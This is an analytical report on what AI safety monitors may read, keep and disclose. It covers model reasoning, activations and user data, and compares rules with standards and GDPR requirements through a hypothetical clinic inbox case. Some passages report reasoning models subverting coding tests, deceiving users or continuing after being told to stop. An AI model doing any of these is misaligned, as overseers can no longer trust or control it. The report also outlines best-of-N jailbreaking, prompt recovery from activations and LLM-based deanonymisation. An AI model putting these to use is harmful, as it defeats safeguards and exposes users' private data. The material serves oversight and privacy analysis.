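# What AI safety monitors may inspect in model reasoning and user data

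## What a safety monitor reads and where its scope is set

Companies that run large language models use software to screen requests, answers and, in some systems, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The software looks for signs of harm, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an automated assistant deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. The same text also contains medical histories, legal advice, salaries, unreleased source code and private letters, much of it about people who have never used the model. Someone therefore has to decide what the software may read, how long the text is stored, when an employee may open it and who outside the company may have it.

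A safety monitor is an automated system that reads model reasoning or user data for signs of harm. Usually it is a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or a second language model with instructions on what to look for. It flags items that may be harmful and need further action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking the response, substituting a safer action and sending the item for closer review as possible next steps. The company that runs the model and its monitors is the provider, and an organisation that buys access is the customer. A monitor's scope defines which data it reads and for what purpose, who else may read them, how long anyone keeps them and who may receive them.

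### What there is to read

Many customers now use models as agents that open files, send mail and run commands through software tools. Each instruction to a tool is a tool call, and what the tool returns is a tool result. Both add to what a monitor can read.

| Material | What it can reveal about the model | What it can reveal about users and others |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions it had | What a person wants, plus anything they paste in |
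| Outputs | Whether it went along with a harmful request or misled the user | The letter, summary or contract the user asked for |
| Tool calls | What an agent did, as opposed to what it reported | Which systems, files and contacts the user works with |
| Tool results | What an agent had in front of it, including hostile instructions hidden in a web page or email | Records about third parties, such as patients or clients |
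| Chain of thought | Plans that do not appear in the output | Private facts copied from the input, and guesses based on them |
| Activations | Signs of a harmful plan that the model never writes down | In principle, the whole input text |
| Account data and metadata | Little beyond how heavily and at what hours it runs | Who pays, who logs in, when and from where |

The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Developers reward the model mainly for its final answer, so its chain of thought can contain things that training has pushed out of the answer, including, as Korbak and colleagues point out, an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes reading the chain of thought to catch models that subverted tests in coding tasks or deceived users. The company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought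 monitorability* (2025) adds that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. However, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the method misses harms that take no complex reasoning.

Reasoning models also copy private facts into their chain of thought. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as name, age and health conditions, and asked whether a given field should be shared with, for example, a restaurant taking a booking. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values. Seven of the eight models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, in 5%. Real data appeared in 19% to 78% of the traces, depending on the model. These were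 open models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the mechanism is simple enough to persist in newer models, because a model deciding whether to share someone's age tends to write the age down. When the researchers forcibly anonymised the reasoning, the models became less useful as agents. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) counts anyone who later gets into stored traces through monitoring or review tools as a possible attacker, so private data can also leak from the monitor's own archive.

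Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A monitor can use them through a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. They matter for safety because harmful reasoning can happen in the activations while the chain of thought looks harmless. They are also not anonymous, because a prompt can be reconstructed from them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard text-generating models two different prompts will, with probability one, produce different internal states. They then built an algorithm that recovers the text from those states one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it adds candidate tokens to the text recovered so far, computes the state each would produce and keeps the one that matches. In a test on GPT-2 Small, a small,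 old model, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average.

The algorithm needs the states at every position in the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says this kind of inversion also requires the model's weights, tokenizer and embedding matrix. These requirements protect users from a thief who steals only the states, unless the model's weights are public, but not from the provider, which has all three. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored states should carry the same data-protection duties as the prompts that produced them.

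A monitor produces new data as it works, which can make account data and metadata more sensitive than they look in the table. OpenAI's developer documentation separates account details, usage statistics and billing from customer content, but the company's abuse-monitoring logs can hold classifier outputs alongside prompts and responses. A label such as "self-harm" on a named account still reveals something about the user after the message is deleted. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) gives the example of a user who shares sleep data without expecting software to infer a health condition from them. It proposes giving stored inferences the same privacy protection as the data they came from.

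### Misuse by people, misbehaviour by models

Providers monitor for people who misuse a model and for models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic cites both concerns in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026). OpenAI's example of model misbehaviour, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

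Whether a request is misuse depends on the person's intention, which is seldom clear from one message. A question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ("covered models" are those the company considers capable enough to need special retention rules) describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Any single variation may look like clumsy phrasing. Another of its examples is stolen login credentials, which show up as abnormal behaviour in an account's traffic. To detect such misuse, a monitor needs many requests, account data and time, and the provider or the customer has to store a lot of innocent traffic.

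Misbehaviour is a gap between what somebody authorised and what the agent did. To find it, a monitor needs the instructions, the tool calls and preferably the chain of thought for the whole task. It less often needs the customer's identity or earlier requests.

The monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works with little information. In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's engineers give it the user's messages and the tool calls, remove the model's own messages and the tool outputs, and call the result "reasoning-blind by design". The classifier therefore lacks the model's reasoning, which OpenAI found highly informative. It also doesn't see a private document that the agent has opened unless the agent copies it into a tool call. Anthropic turned auto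 mode on by default for four of its plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### One email and five limits

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an agent to sort its inbox. The agent fetches an email from a patient who says she has felt sick every morning for two weeks and would like an earlier appointment. It opens her record, which lists lithium for bipolar disorder. In its chain of thought, it notes her name, diagnosis and medication, and reasons that she may be pregnant and that lithium can harm a foetus. It concludes there that a doctor should see the message today, then outputs only the word "urgent".

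Scope can limit what happens next at five points, the earliest of which is automated reading. A monitor that reads only outputs receives the one word. A monitor built like Claude Code's receives the clinic's instructions and the tool call to open a particular record. If it also reads the chain of thought, it receives the diagnosis and the agent's suspicion that the patient is pregnant, which appears in no record and may not have occurred to the patient. Withholding the tool results would then do little to protect the patient's privacy, because the agent has copied them into its reasoning.

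Retention means keeping content after the model has finished processing it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's standard terms for developers have set the same period, with similar exceptions. OpenAI describes the logged content as including "prompts and responses", and a clinic manager could not tell from those words whether the agent's reasoning counts as a response. If the clinic deletes the email the next morning, that does not change how long the provider keeps its copy. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions. In 2026, a dispute arose over whether zero data retention should extend to the most capable models.

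Suppose the agent also noted the blood level at which lithium becomes toxic, and a monitor that looks for poisoning plots flags the passage. The flag is a false positive, meaning the flagged item is harmless, but someone may have to read the text to find out, a step called human review. Under Anthropic's rules for covered models, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled path, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The reviewer may clear the flag in a minute, but she will already have seen the patient's name, illness and perhaps pregnancy. The flag can also extend the retention period. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from September 2026, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years.

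Further use covers whatever the provider does with the content beyond checking it. The provider might warn the clinic, close its account, or train the next monitor on the transcript, since a mistaken flag is a useful example for a classifier. Anthropic's 2024 policy, *Data input controls and audit*, similarly allowed consumer chats flagged for review to be used in training models for the company's trust and safety team. The policy did not settle the question for a clinic buying a commercial service.

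Disclosure means passing content to someone outside the company, such as the police, a court or an outside evaluator. The clinic cannot prevent all disclosure by contract. If a parent emailed a photograph of a child's rash and an image classifier flagged it as sexual abuse material, OpenAI would keep the picture for manual review even under zero data retention. If it still appeared to be abuse material after review, the law would require the company to report it.

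### Has anyone read it?

After the automated stage, software has read the patient's record but no person has. Providers' promises often cover only access by people. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "employees can't see it" does not mean "systems can't see it", because the company's software has to unlock and read the data to scan it, wherever it is stored. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for some covered models. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the option changes only the retention and review of stored data, so real-time classifiers still read all traffic.

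OpenAI's terms distinguish storing data from letting a person read it more clearly than most. The company reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under "Private Retention", it keeps the content in encrypted logs, and no person reads it unless the law requires that. Under "Safety Retention", it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and a person may read it. A clinic that has signed OpenAI's healthcare addendum can send patient data under either arrangement. Private Retention stores more of that data, but a person is more likely to read it under Safety Retention.

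People disagree about how much automated reading intrudes on privacy if no person ever looks. A classifier will not recognise a neighbour or gossip about her, but it reads everyone's data, and its flag can lead to action against an account. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 2021 European Court of Human Rights judgment on bulk interception by British intelligence, the UK government argued that the agencies meaningfully interfered with privacy only when they selected communications for examination. The court disagreed. It divided interception into four stages: collection with initial storage, mostly automated searching, examination by an analyst, and later use and sharing. It held that the right to private life applies at all four and that the interference grows with each stage. *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary from the Information Law and Policy Centre, notes the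 drawback that the court stopped treating access to the data as a separate and further interference. The judgment concerns states, not AI companies, but its staged approach fits the clinic's case better than the government's argument does, because software has already read, labelled and stored the patient's history by the time a reviewer opens the file.

One industry group that worked with Anthropic on its new safeguards said the main questions are who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look. Each can be answered with a general standard, such as "no more than necessary", or with a rule that fixes the outcome in advance. Either way, the clinic mostly has to take the provider's word, because as of early September 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its new monitoring design. Who sets each of the five limits,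 is it a standard or a rule, and how could the clinic or its patient check that it holds?

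## General privacy standards compared with categorical rules

Someone has to apply a general standard, such as "no more than necessary", case by case. A categorical rule, such as "no employee opens a conversation unless the classifier has flagged it", settles a class of cases in advance. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, relies heavily on the standard of necessity. Providers' terms often combine rules and standards. OpenAI's 30-day limit on abuse-monitoring logs is a rule, and the exception for logs it reasonably needs to prevent harm is a standard.

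### When it pays to decide in advance

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is worked out. The lawmaker settles what a rule requires before anyone acts, while what a standard requires is settled afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply, both for people trying to comply and for whoever judges them later.

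Since the provider pays the drafting cost once and the cost of applying the norm every time, the number of cases matters a great deal. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 to write, because lawyers and engineers must think through the cases beforehand, and 0.1 to apply to each case. A standard costs 100,000 to write and 2 per case, because someone has to think each time. For *n* cases:

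- rule: 1,000,000 + 0.1*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 2*n*

The two are equal when *n* is 900,000 / 1.9, or about 474,000, and above that the rule costs less. If the rule fits real cases less well than a thoughtful judge would, and its mistakes (innocent files opened, attacks missed) cost an average of 0.5 per case, the break-even point rises to 900,000 / 1.4, or about 643,000. If the mistakes cost more than 1.9 per case, the rule costs more no matter how many cases there are.

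At a large provider, the number of requests a monitor screens quickly passes either figure, while the number of decisions about giving a file to the police may never reach them. If cost were the only consideration, we would expect rules for screening and retention, and standards for rare and serious decisions such as disclosure. The figures also depend on the rule lasting. If new attacks force the provider to rewrite it every year, the savings from each version have to cover its drafting cost within a year.

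Kaplow distinguishes timing from detail, which people often confuse. Rules and standards can each be simple or complicated, and many complaints that rules are crude are really objections to short rules. In the example, spending another 200,000 on finer distinctions that cut mistakes from 0.5 to 0.2 per case would pay for itself after about 667,000 cases.

The calculation includes everyone's costs, but a provider choosing its terms may count only its own. The provider pays to draft the terms, while the clinic pays its lawyer to work out what "reasonably needs" allows. This gives providers a reason to prefer standards even where a rule would be cheaper overall.

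### What the decision should depend on

Kaplow's analysis concerns when to settle the content of a norm. Much privacy scholarship uses the theory of contextual integrity to decide what that content should be. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum (2019) summarizes the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and secrecy is only one way to achieve this. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social setting. For example, these norms allow a patient's doctor, but not an advertiser, to learn her diagnosis.

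A description of an information flow must specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. Consent is one such principle. A search warrant is another, since it lets information reach the police only after a judge has found probable cause. Nissenbaum argues that if one of the five is left out, different people will fill the gap differently. Her example is a camera in a public square. The people on film can no longer see who is watching them, so the terms have changed, even though the camera's defenders point out that passers-by could always see one another.

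In the clinic's case, the patient gave her symptoms to her doctor's staff, in confidence, to get an appointment. When a monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the patient is still the subject, but the sender is the clinic's software and the recipient is a technology company. The information now includes a guess that she is pregnant, and the terms come from a contract she has never seen.

Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms, so she initially treats a change like this as a violation. She then asks who gains and loses, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether the new flow serves the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them. But she accepts that health officials may sometimes override a patient's wishes to stop a disease from spreading, and an AI provider could make a similar argument about poisoning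 plots.

Much depends on which context the monitor belongs to. In PrivaCI's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to applying the theory, identifying the context is the first step, before describing the flow. The clinic will call this healthcare, while the provider's security team will call it abuse prevention, where reading a suspect's messages is ordinary. They can use the theory to argue their cases better, but it doesn't settle who is right.

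Contextual integrity also has two gaps that matter here. The first is that its five parameters do not include what the recipient does with the information. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta pressed her to add use as a sixth, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Without that parameter, checking a transcript for danger and training a model on it can count as the same flow. The second gap is data that seem to have no meaning, such as mouse clicks or bare coordinates, which she says the theory's norms do not cover at all. Activations seem to be that kind of data, although Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the whole prompt can be recovered from them.

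Checking all five parameters for every request would be slow, and Nissenbaum allows shortcuts in closed settings. A hospital's access-control system can treat some of them as given because it handles a limited set of people and records. A provider of a general-purpose model can't do that so easily, because a clinic, a bank and a crime novelist may all send text through the same monitor.

### A law that offers both

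American health privacy law lets organisations use either a general standard or a categorical rule to de-identify health information. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), health information loses its protection once it neither identifies the patient nor gives a reasonable basis for identifying her. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers the privacy rules, describes two ways to meet this condition in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

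Safe Harbor is mostly a rule. The clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and every part of a date except the year. Some entries are very exact. For example, the clinic may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. But the last entry, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, takes judgement. The clinic must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. Mondaq, a legal news service, cites the guidance's example of a patient who is the former president of a state university. If the notes mention her old job, deleting her name achieves little in hiding who she is.

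The other method, Expert Determination, is a standard. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold for that risk and does not require the expert to hold a particular degree. The expert must document the methods and results but, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), may calculate several kinds of risk from different perspectives. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about whether the same file meets the standard.

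Safe Harbor can remove details that researchers need. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) gives the example of social and public health studies that need more precise locations than a three-digit ZIP code. It adds that Safe Harbor's fixed list lowers an organisation's legal risk, which probably explains much of its appeal.

The list also does not cover the patient's lithium, her bipolar disorder or the suspected pregnancy, and anyone who works at the clinic might recognise her from these details. Strangers can increasingly identify people from similar information. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic's interview project from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. To match people across two databases,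 they had a language model extract revealing details, search for similar profiles and then reason about the best candidates. The method would probably do worse on a patient who does not write about herself online, as these people do, but it works on raw text and needs none of the listed identifiers.

An expert can take new tools like this into account, and some experts put an expiry date on their findings for that reason. A finding made before such tools existed, with no expiry date, may badly understate the risk.

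Either method is harder to apply to ordinary prose than to a database, where names have their own column. According to the TMA Privacy Office (2014), which served the US military health system, the actual-knowledge standard determines when an organisation must redact free text. The rule therefore depends on a standard for the kind of text a monitor mostly reads. Software for finding names in free text also varies in accuracy. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source, while tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97%.

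Under either method, once a record counts as de-identified, the privacy rules no longer restrict its use or disclosure, even though HHS accepts that some risk of identification always remains. A provider that removed identifiers before human review would still need further limits on what happened to the text afterwards.

### Four kinds of categorical rule

Most categorical rules for monitors depend on the type of data, the capability of the model, who is reading, or an event that has to happen first.

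A rule that monitors may not read health information is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it would shield someone asking how much lithium kills from monitoring, and an attacker who knew of the rule could present any request as part of a medical story. It is too narrow because the patient's email contains no diagnosis. The email mentions only two weeks of feeling sick, and the agent inferred the rest. The rule is also hard to apply, since some software has to read a text to find out that it is about health.

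Anthropic's rule for covered models is based on capability, which makes sense if the worst harms require the strongest models. However, a clinic that uses a strong model to sort its inbox falls under the same retention terms as a laboratory working with viruses, while a fraudster who needs only a weak model does not. As ordinary products become more capable, a fixed threshold will also cover more routine work.

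"No employee reads this" restricts who may read the data, and is probably the easiest promise for a patient to understand. Taken literally, it doesn't cover contractors, outside evaluators, the police or the provider's own software. It can also hurt the customer: if a monitor wrongly flags the lithium note as a poisoning plot and no person may check it, the provider has to trust the flag or ignore it, and trusting it might mean suspending the clinic's account.

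An event rule lets reviewers open the data only after a specified event, usually a flag. The rule is weak because the provider controls the event. If a classifier flags one in a thousand of 10 million conversations, reviewers may open 10,000. If engineers lower the threshold until it flags one in a hundred, reviewers may open 100,000, even though the rule's wording hasn't changed. At any threshold, the rule exposes some innocent people and prevents reviewers from seeing harms that the classifier misses.

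Nissenbaum's parameters help explain why each kind of rule fails. She objects to accounts that base privacy on a single factor, such as whether information is "sensitive", and three of these rules come close to doing that. One fixes the information type, one the recipient and one the transmission principle. The capability rule fixes none of the five parameters because it describes the tool rather than the flow of information. Combining rules helps. Letting only approved reviewers read only the flagged passage, and only after a flag, is much tighter than any one of those conditions. But none of the four rules limits what the reader may then do with the information, so a promise about use has to be made separately.

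### Predictability and fit

Customers can plan around a rule. A clinic that knows its content will be deleted after 30 days can tell its patients so, but one that knows only that content is kept "as long as necessary" can tell them very little. Kaplow argues that people are also more likely to follow a norm when they can easily find out what it requires. In monitoring, those people include the provider's own engineers and reviewers, who make quick decisions and seldom have a lawyer to consult.

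Rules are also easier to audit. An auditor with a complete access log can check whether anyone opened a conversation before the classifier flagged it, and a program could do most of this checking. To check whether each reading was necessary, she would have to read the conversations and judge every case again, which would expose the patient's data to one more person.

A third argument concerns mission creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the original one. A monitor built to find biological weapons can also find spam, pirated films or employees who criticise their employer. A provider can stretch "necessary for safety" a long way toward such uses without changing the text, but it has to change a list of permitted purposes openly. This argument for rules is strong but not decisive, because a provider can also widen a rule through its definitions, as with the flag threshold.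 Customers would need to be able to see changes to thresholds and lists of covered models as well as to the main text.

One argument for general standards is that attackers adapt. A promise never to compare one request with another might have seemed sensible before best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of variations on one prompt. Under a standard, the provider could have started comparing requests as soon as it noticed the pattern. Attackers can also learn from a published rule what isn't monitored. A vague standard makes that harder to work out, but it also leaves patients who use the service unsure what may be inspected.

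In principle, standards also fit the context better, since they allow different treatment of an attacker and a repair engineer who ask about the same software flaw. In practice, the people applying a standard have to know how to use that discretion. The report on a privacy workshop that OpenAI (2026) organised in Dublin says there is "no single template" for putting data minimisation (collecting and keeping only what one needs) into practice. An engineer told only to minimise data may reasonably keep whatever the previous engineer kept.

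On balance, the arguments favour categorical rules where the provider has an interest in stretching the limit and outsiders can't see it doing so, which is largely true of human access to the material and further use of it. They favour general standards for deciding what counts as dangerous, because threats change fast and nobody can list them all in advance.

### When a language model applies the standard

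Kaplow assumed that people would apply the law. A provider can now give a language model a written policy of several pages and ask it to judge every request, which changes the costs. The next table keeps the drafting costs from the illustrative example, assuming that a model applies the standard for 0.2 per case instead of 2.

| Who applies the standard | Rule, per case | Standard, per case | Rule is cheaper above |
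|---|---|---|---|
| People; the rule makes no errors | 0.1 | 2 | about 474,000 cases |
| People; the rule's errors cost 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | about 643,000 cases |
| A model that makes no errors; the rule's errors cost 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | never |
| A model whose errors cost 0.6; the rule's errors cost 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 million cases |

Using a model to judge each case takes little time or money, which removes much of the old reason for preferring rules when there are many cases. The choice between standards and rules then depends on how often the model is wrong and whether its errors are consistent.

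The evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. The reasoning models that Green and colleagues tested mostly did not follow a clear written instruction to use placeholders for personal details, though they were doing a task rather than judging someone else's text. The nursing-note result comes from a trained detector, not a model reading a policy, but it suggests that good performance on one hospital's notes may not carry over to another's. Testing is also difficult because the reference answers have gaps. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that prompts written for a particular institution recovered identifiers that both the de-identification software and the reference answers had missed.

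None of these results shows whether a model gives the same verdict on the same case twice. A provider could easily measure this by running a fixed set of cases several times, with slight changes in wording, and repeating the test whenever it changes the model. If even one verdict in a thousand changes on a second run, the verdicts on 10,000 of every 10 million requests depend on chance.

When a provider replaces the model behind its monitor, the same written policy may produce different decisions, much as a new judge might apply an old statute differently. But a new judge takes only some of the cases, while the new model takes all of them at once, and the clinic probably won't hear about the change.

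The provider or an auditor can test a model judge on thousands of invented cases before it is used on real ones, more easily than they could test a human judge. This gives a standard some of the predictability of a rule. Customers would get that predictability only if the provider published the test cases and results along with the policy. Publishing everything would help attackers, so the provider would probably withhold some cases.

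Judging context also intrudes more on privacy, because the model has to see the context. To tell a worried nurse from a poisoner, it may need the whole conversation, the tool results and perhaps the account's history, whereas a cruder rule could work from a single tool call.

### A rule with a standard as its exception

Most real norms combine a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for cases the rule fits badly. In the running example, drafting both costs the provider 1,100,000. If 2 cases in 100 go to the exception, at 2 each, the average cost is 0.14 per case, and the mixed form is cheaper than a pure standard above about 538,000 cases. This assumes that the cases the rule would get wrong go to the exception, which can happen only if somebody notices that they are unusual.

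An exception to a categorical rule can strengthen or weaken a person's privacy. HIPAA's actual-knowledge clause strengthens it, because a record can remain under the privacy rules even after the clinic has removed every listed identifier. OpenAI's exception to its 30-day retention limit weakens it by letting the company keep data it would otherwise have to delete. Exceptions that weaken privacy need closer scrutiny, because the organisation that benefits from them also decides when they apply.

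A search warrant deals with this problem by having a judge, not the police, apply the standard of probable cause. A provider could similarly require approval from a person outside the safety team, accept only reasons from a closed list, and make each approval expire. It could also publish how often it used the exception. If reviewers relied on "serious harm" for 20 files last year and 20,000 this year, customers would learn something important from the count without seeing any files.

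## What data protection and communications law allows providers to read and keep

The clinic's location determines how much of its data a provider may lawfully read. In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground for every use of personal data, even automated reading that lasts a fraction of a second. United States federal law forbids intercepting other people's communications, but it leaves companies largely free to read what they hold on their own systems and to keep most content as long as they like.

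### Who answers for a safety log

Suppose first that the clinic is in Dublin, where its provider, like many American AI companies, has its European headquarters. The GDPR then applies to both. It divides responsibility between a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the agent sorts the inbox, the clinic is the controller and the provider is its processor.

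Safety monitoring usually makes the provider a controller for that activity, whatever the contract calls it, because the provider decides what to look for, how long to keep the log and what to do about a flag. Under Article 28, a processor that chooses purposes without authority breaches the regulation and also takes on a controller's duties.

The clinic could instead commission the monitoring itself and set its terms, which would keep the provider in the role of processor. This works better for catching misbehaving agents than for catching misuse by customers, because a clinic wants to know when its agent deletes records, but a customer committing fraud won't commission monitoring of its own activity.

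As a controller, the provider must tell people what it does with their data. But the provider received the patient's data through the clinic, and under the GDPR's recitals (the numbered explanations before its articles), a company need not inform people if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The patient may therefore never learn that the log exists, which would make it hard to exercise her right to object to it.

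### A 30-day log, step by step

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires controllers to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to reuse them in incompatible ways. Data minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation allows controllers to keep them only for as long as the purpose requires. All three are general standards, and none sets a number of days. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate compliance, a duty that the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* lists alongside these three.

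Article 6 then requires one of six legal grounds. Consent works badly for a safety log, because an attacker would refuse it and nobody has asked the patient. The most likely ground is "legitimate interests", which has three conditions: the controller must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the regulators' joint body, published draft guidance on this test for consultation in *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2024). OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring log is a good case for applying the test.

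The provider's interest must be lawful, precisely articulated and present, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft Guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024). "Safety" is too vague, but "finding accounts that use the model to write malware" would probably be precise enough. The legitimate interests listed in the GDPR's recitals include network security, such as preventing unauthorised access and malicious code, and reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases. These fit hackers better than they fit an agent that ignores its instructions, although a provider could surely describe its interest in detecting such an agent precisely too.

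Necessity is harder to show. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Principles of Data Protection* that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should limit storage to a strict minimum. A classifier can block a plainly dangerous request without storing anything. The provider therefore has to justify keeping a log by what can be found in it across several requests, and to justify keeping it for 30 days rather than seven.

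Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and wants to justify keeping logs for 30 days instead of seven. A 30-day log holds 300 million conversations, and a seven-day log holds 70 million. The provider's analysts find 100 attack campaigns using the 30-day log, then determine that seven days would have been enough to find 90 of them. The provider would therefore be storing 230 million more conversations to find ten more campaigns, or 23 million for each.

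Now suppose the provider deletes most content after seven days but keeps the 1% of conversations from suspicious accounts for 30 days. It stores 72.3 million conversations and finds 98 campaigns. Keeping everything for 30 days then looks hard to defend, unless the two missed campaigns could have killed people. The provider has to repeat the calculation for each kind of data, because finding stolen credentials may require a month of login records but no prompts.

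The last step weighs the provider's interest against those of the people in the log. Morgan Lewis' *When can data controllers rely on legitimate interests for data processing* (2024) reports that the reasonable expectations of the "average" data subject play a significant role. The clinic's receptionist probably expects an AI company to check for abuse, and may have read the terms. The patient, who was writing to her doctor, probably doesn't expect it. Strong safeguards, such as encryption and tight limits on human review, count in the provider's favour, while a real chance of a false report to the police counts against it. If the patient found out and objected, the provider would have to show a compelling interest that overrides hers.

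A provider could probably keep logs of ordinary business content for a short time under the GDPR if it had a narrow purpose and evidence to justify the retention period. But the GDPR doesn't require the provider to publish its reasoning, so the clinic can't see whether anyone compared keeping the logs for 30 days with keeping them for seven.

### Health data

Article 9 is much closer to a categorical rule. It forbids the use of health data, along with data about religion, politics, sex life and several other subjects, unless an exception on a fixed list applies, and legitimate interests are not on that list.

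None of the exceptions fits a safety log well. The patient could give explicit consent, but the provider has no contact with her. EU or national law could permit the monitoring for reasons of substantial public interest, but legislators would have to pass such a law first. The exception for healthcare covers the clinic's own use of her record and is hard to apply to a technology company looking for poisoners.

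The EU's Court of Justice has also read the prohibition broadly. In 2022 it held that the prohibition covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, which would probably include the agent's guess that the patient is pregnant. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies to all data collected together if even one item is sensitive. It was more lenient with search engines in 2019, when it held that the prohibition binds them only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A provider could argue that it, too, comes across health data without looking for them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument about a log the provider chose to keep, and this is the weakest point in the European case for storing full content.

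Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts. The assessment is valuable because the controller has to write down its reasons, but the controller is assessing its own processing and need not publish the result.

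### A proposed change for AI

The European Commission wants to amend parts of this law through its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital legislation. Under one new article, processing necessary for developing and operating an AI system "may be pursued for legitimate interests". European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, kept the article in February 2026. The Council's presidency moved the provision to a recital in May, and a new presidency restored it as an article in September. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own.

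People disagree about how much the clause would change. According to The Paypers, the campaign group noyb thinks it would make AI processing generally lawful by presuming that a company's interest overrides the individual's. European Law Blog notes that the three-part test would remain, but warns that lawmakers would settle in advance part of what a controller must now establish case by case. The EDPB had already accepted in a 2024 opinion that legitimate interests can support AI development and deployment, subject to that case-by-case assessment.

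The narrower reading fits the quoted wording better. Under that reading, the clause would do little to justify safety logs, because it would help mostly with naming a legitimate interest, which is already the easiest step. The provider would still have to justify keeping the logs for 30 days.

Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) describes a separate proposal that could matter more. It would make an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data when the purpose is developing or operating AI systems, and the Council has added safeguards. If "operating" includes monitoring, the exception might fill the gap in Article 9.

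The Council would also clarify when coded data count as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same file may be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonably likely way to identify anyone. This could make it easier to share transcripts with outside evaluators, but it would help less with a log that the provider can match to its own account records.

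### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

EU law has one categorical permission to scan private communications, which is for finding child sexual abuse material. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps as well as telephone companies. Regulation 2021/1232 gave webmail and messaging apps a temporary exemption so that they could keep scanning for this material voluntarily.

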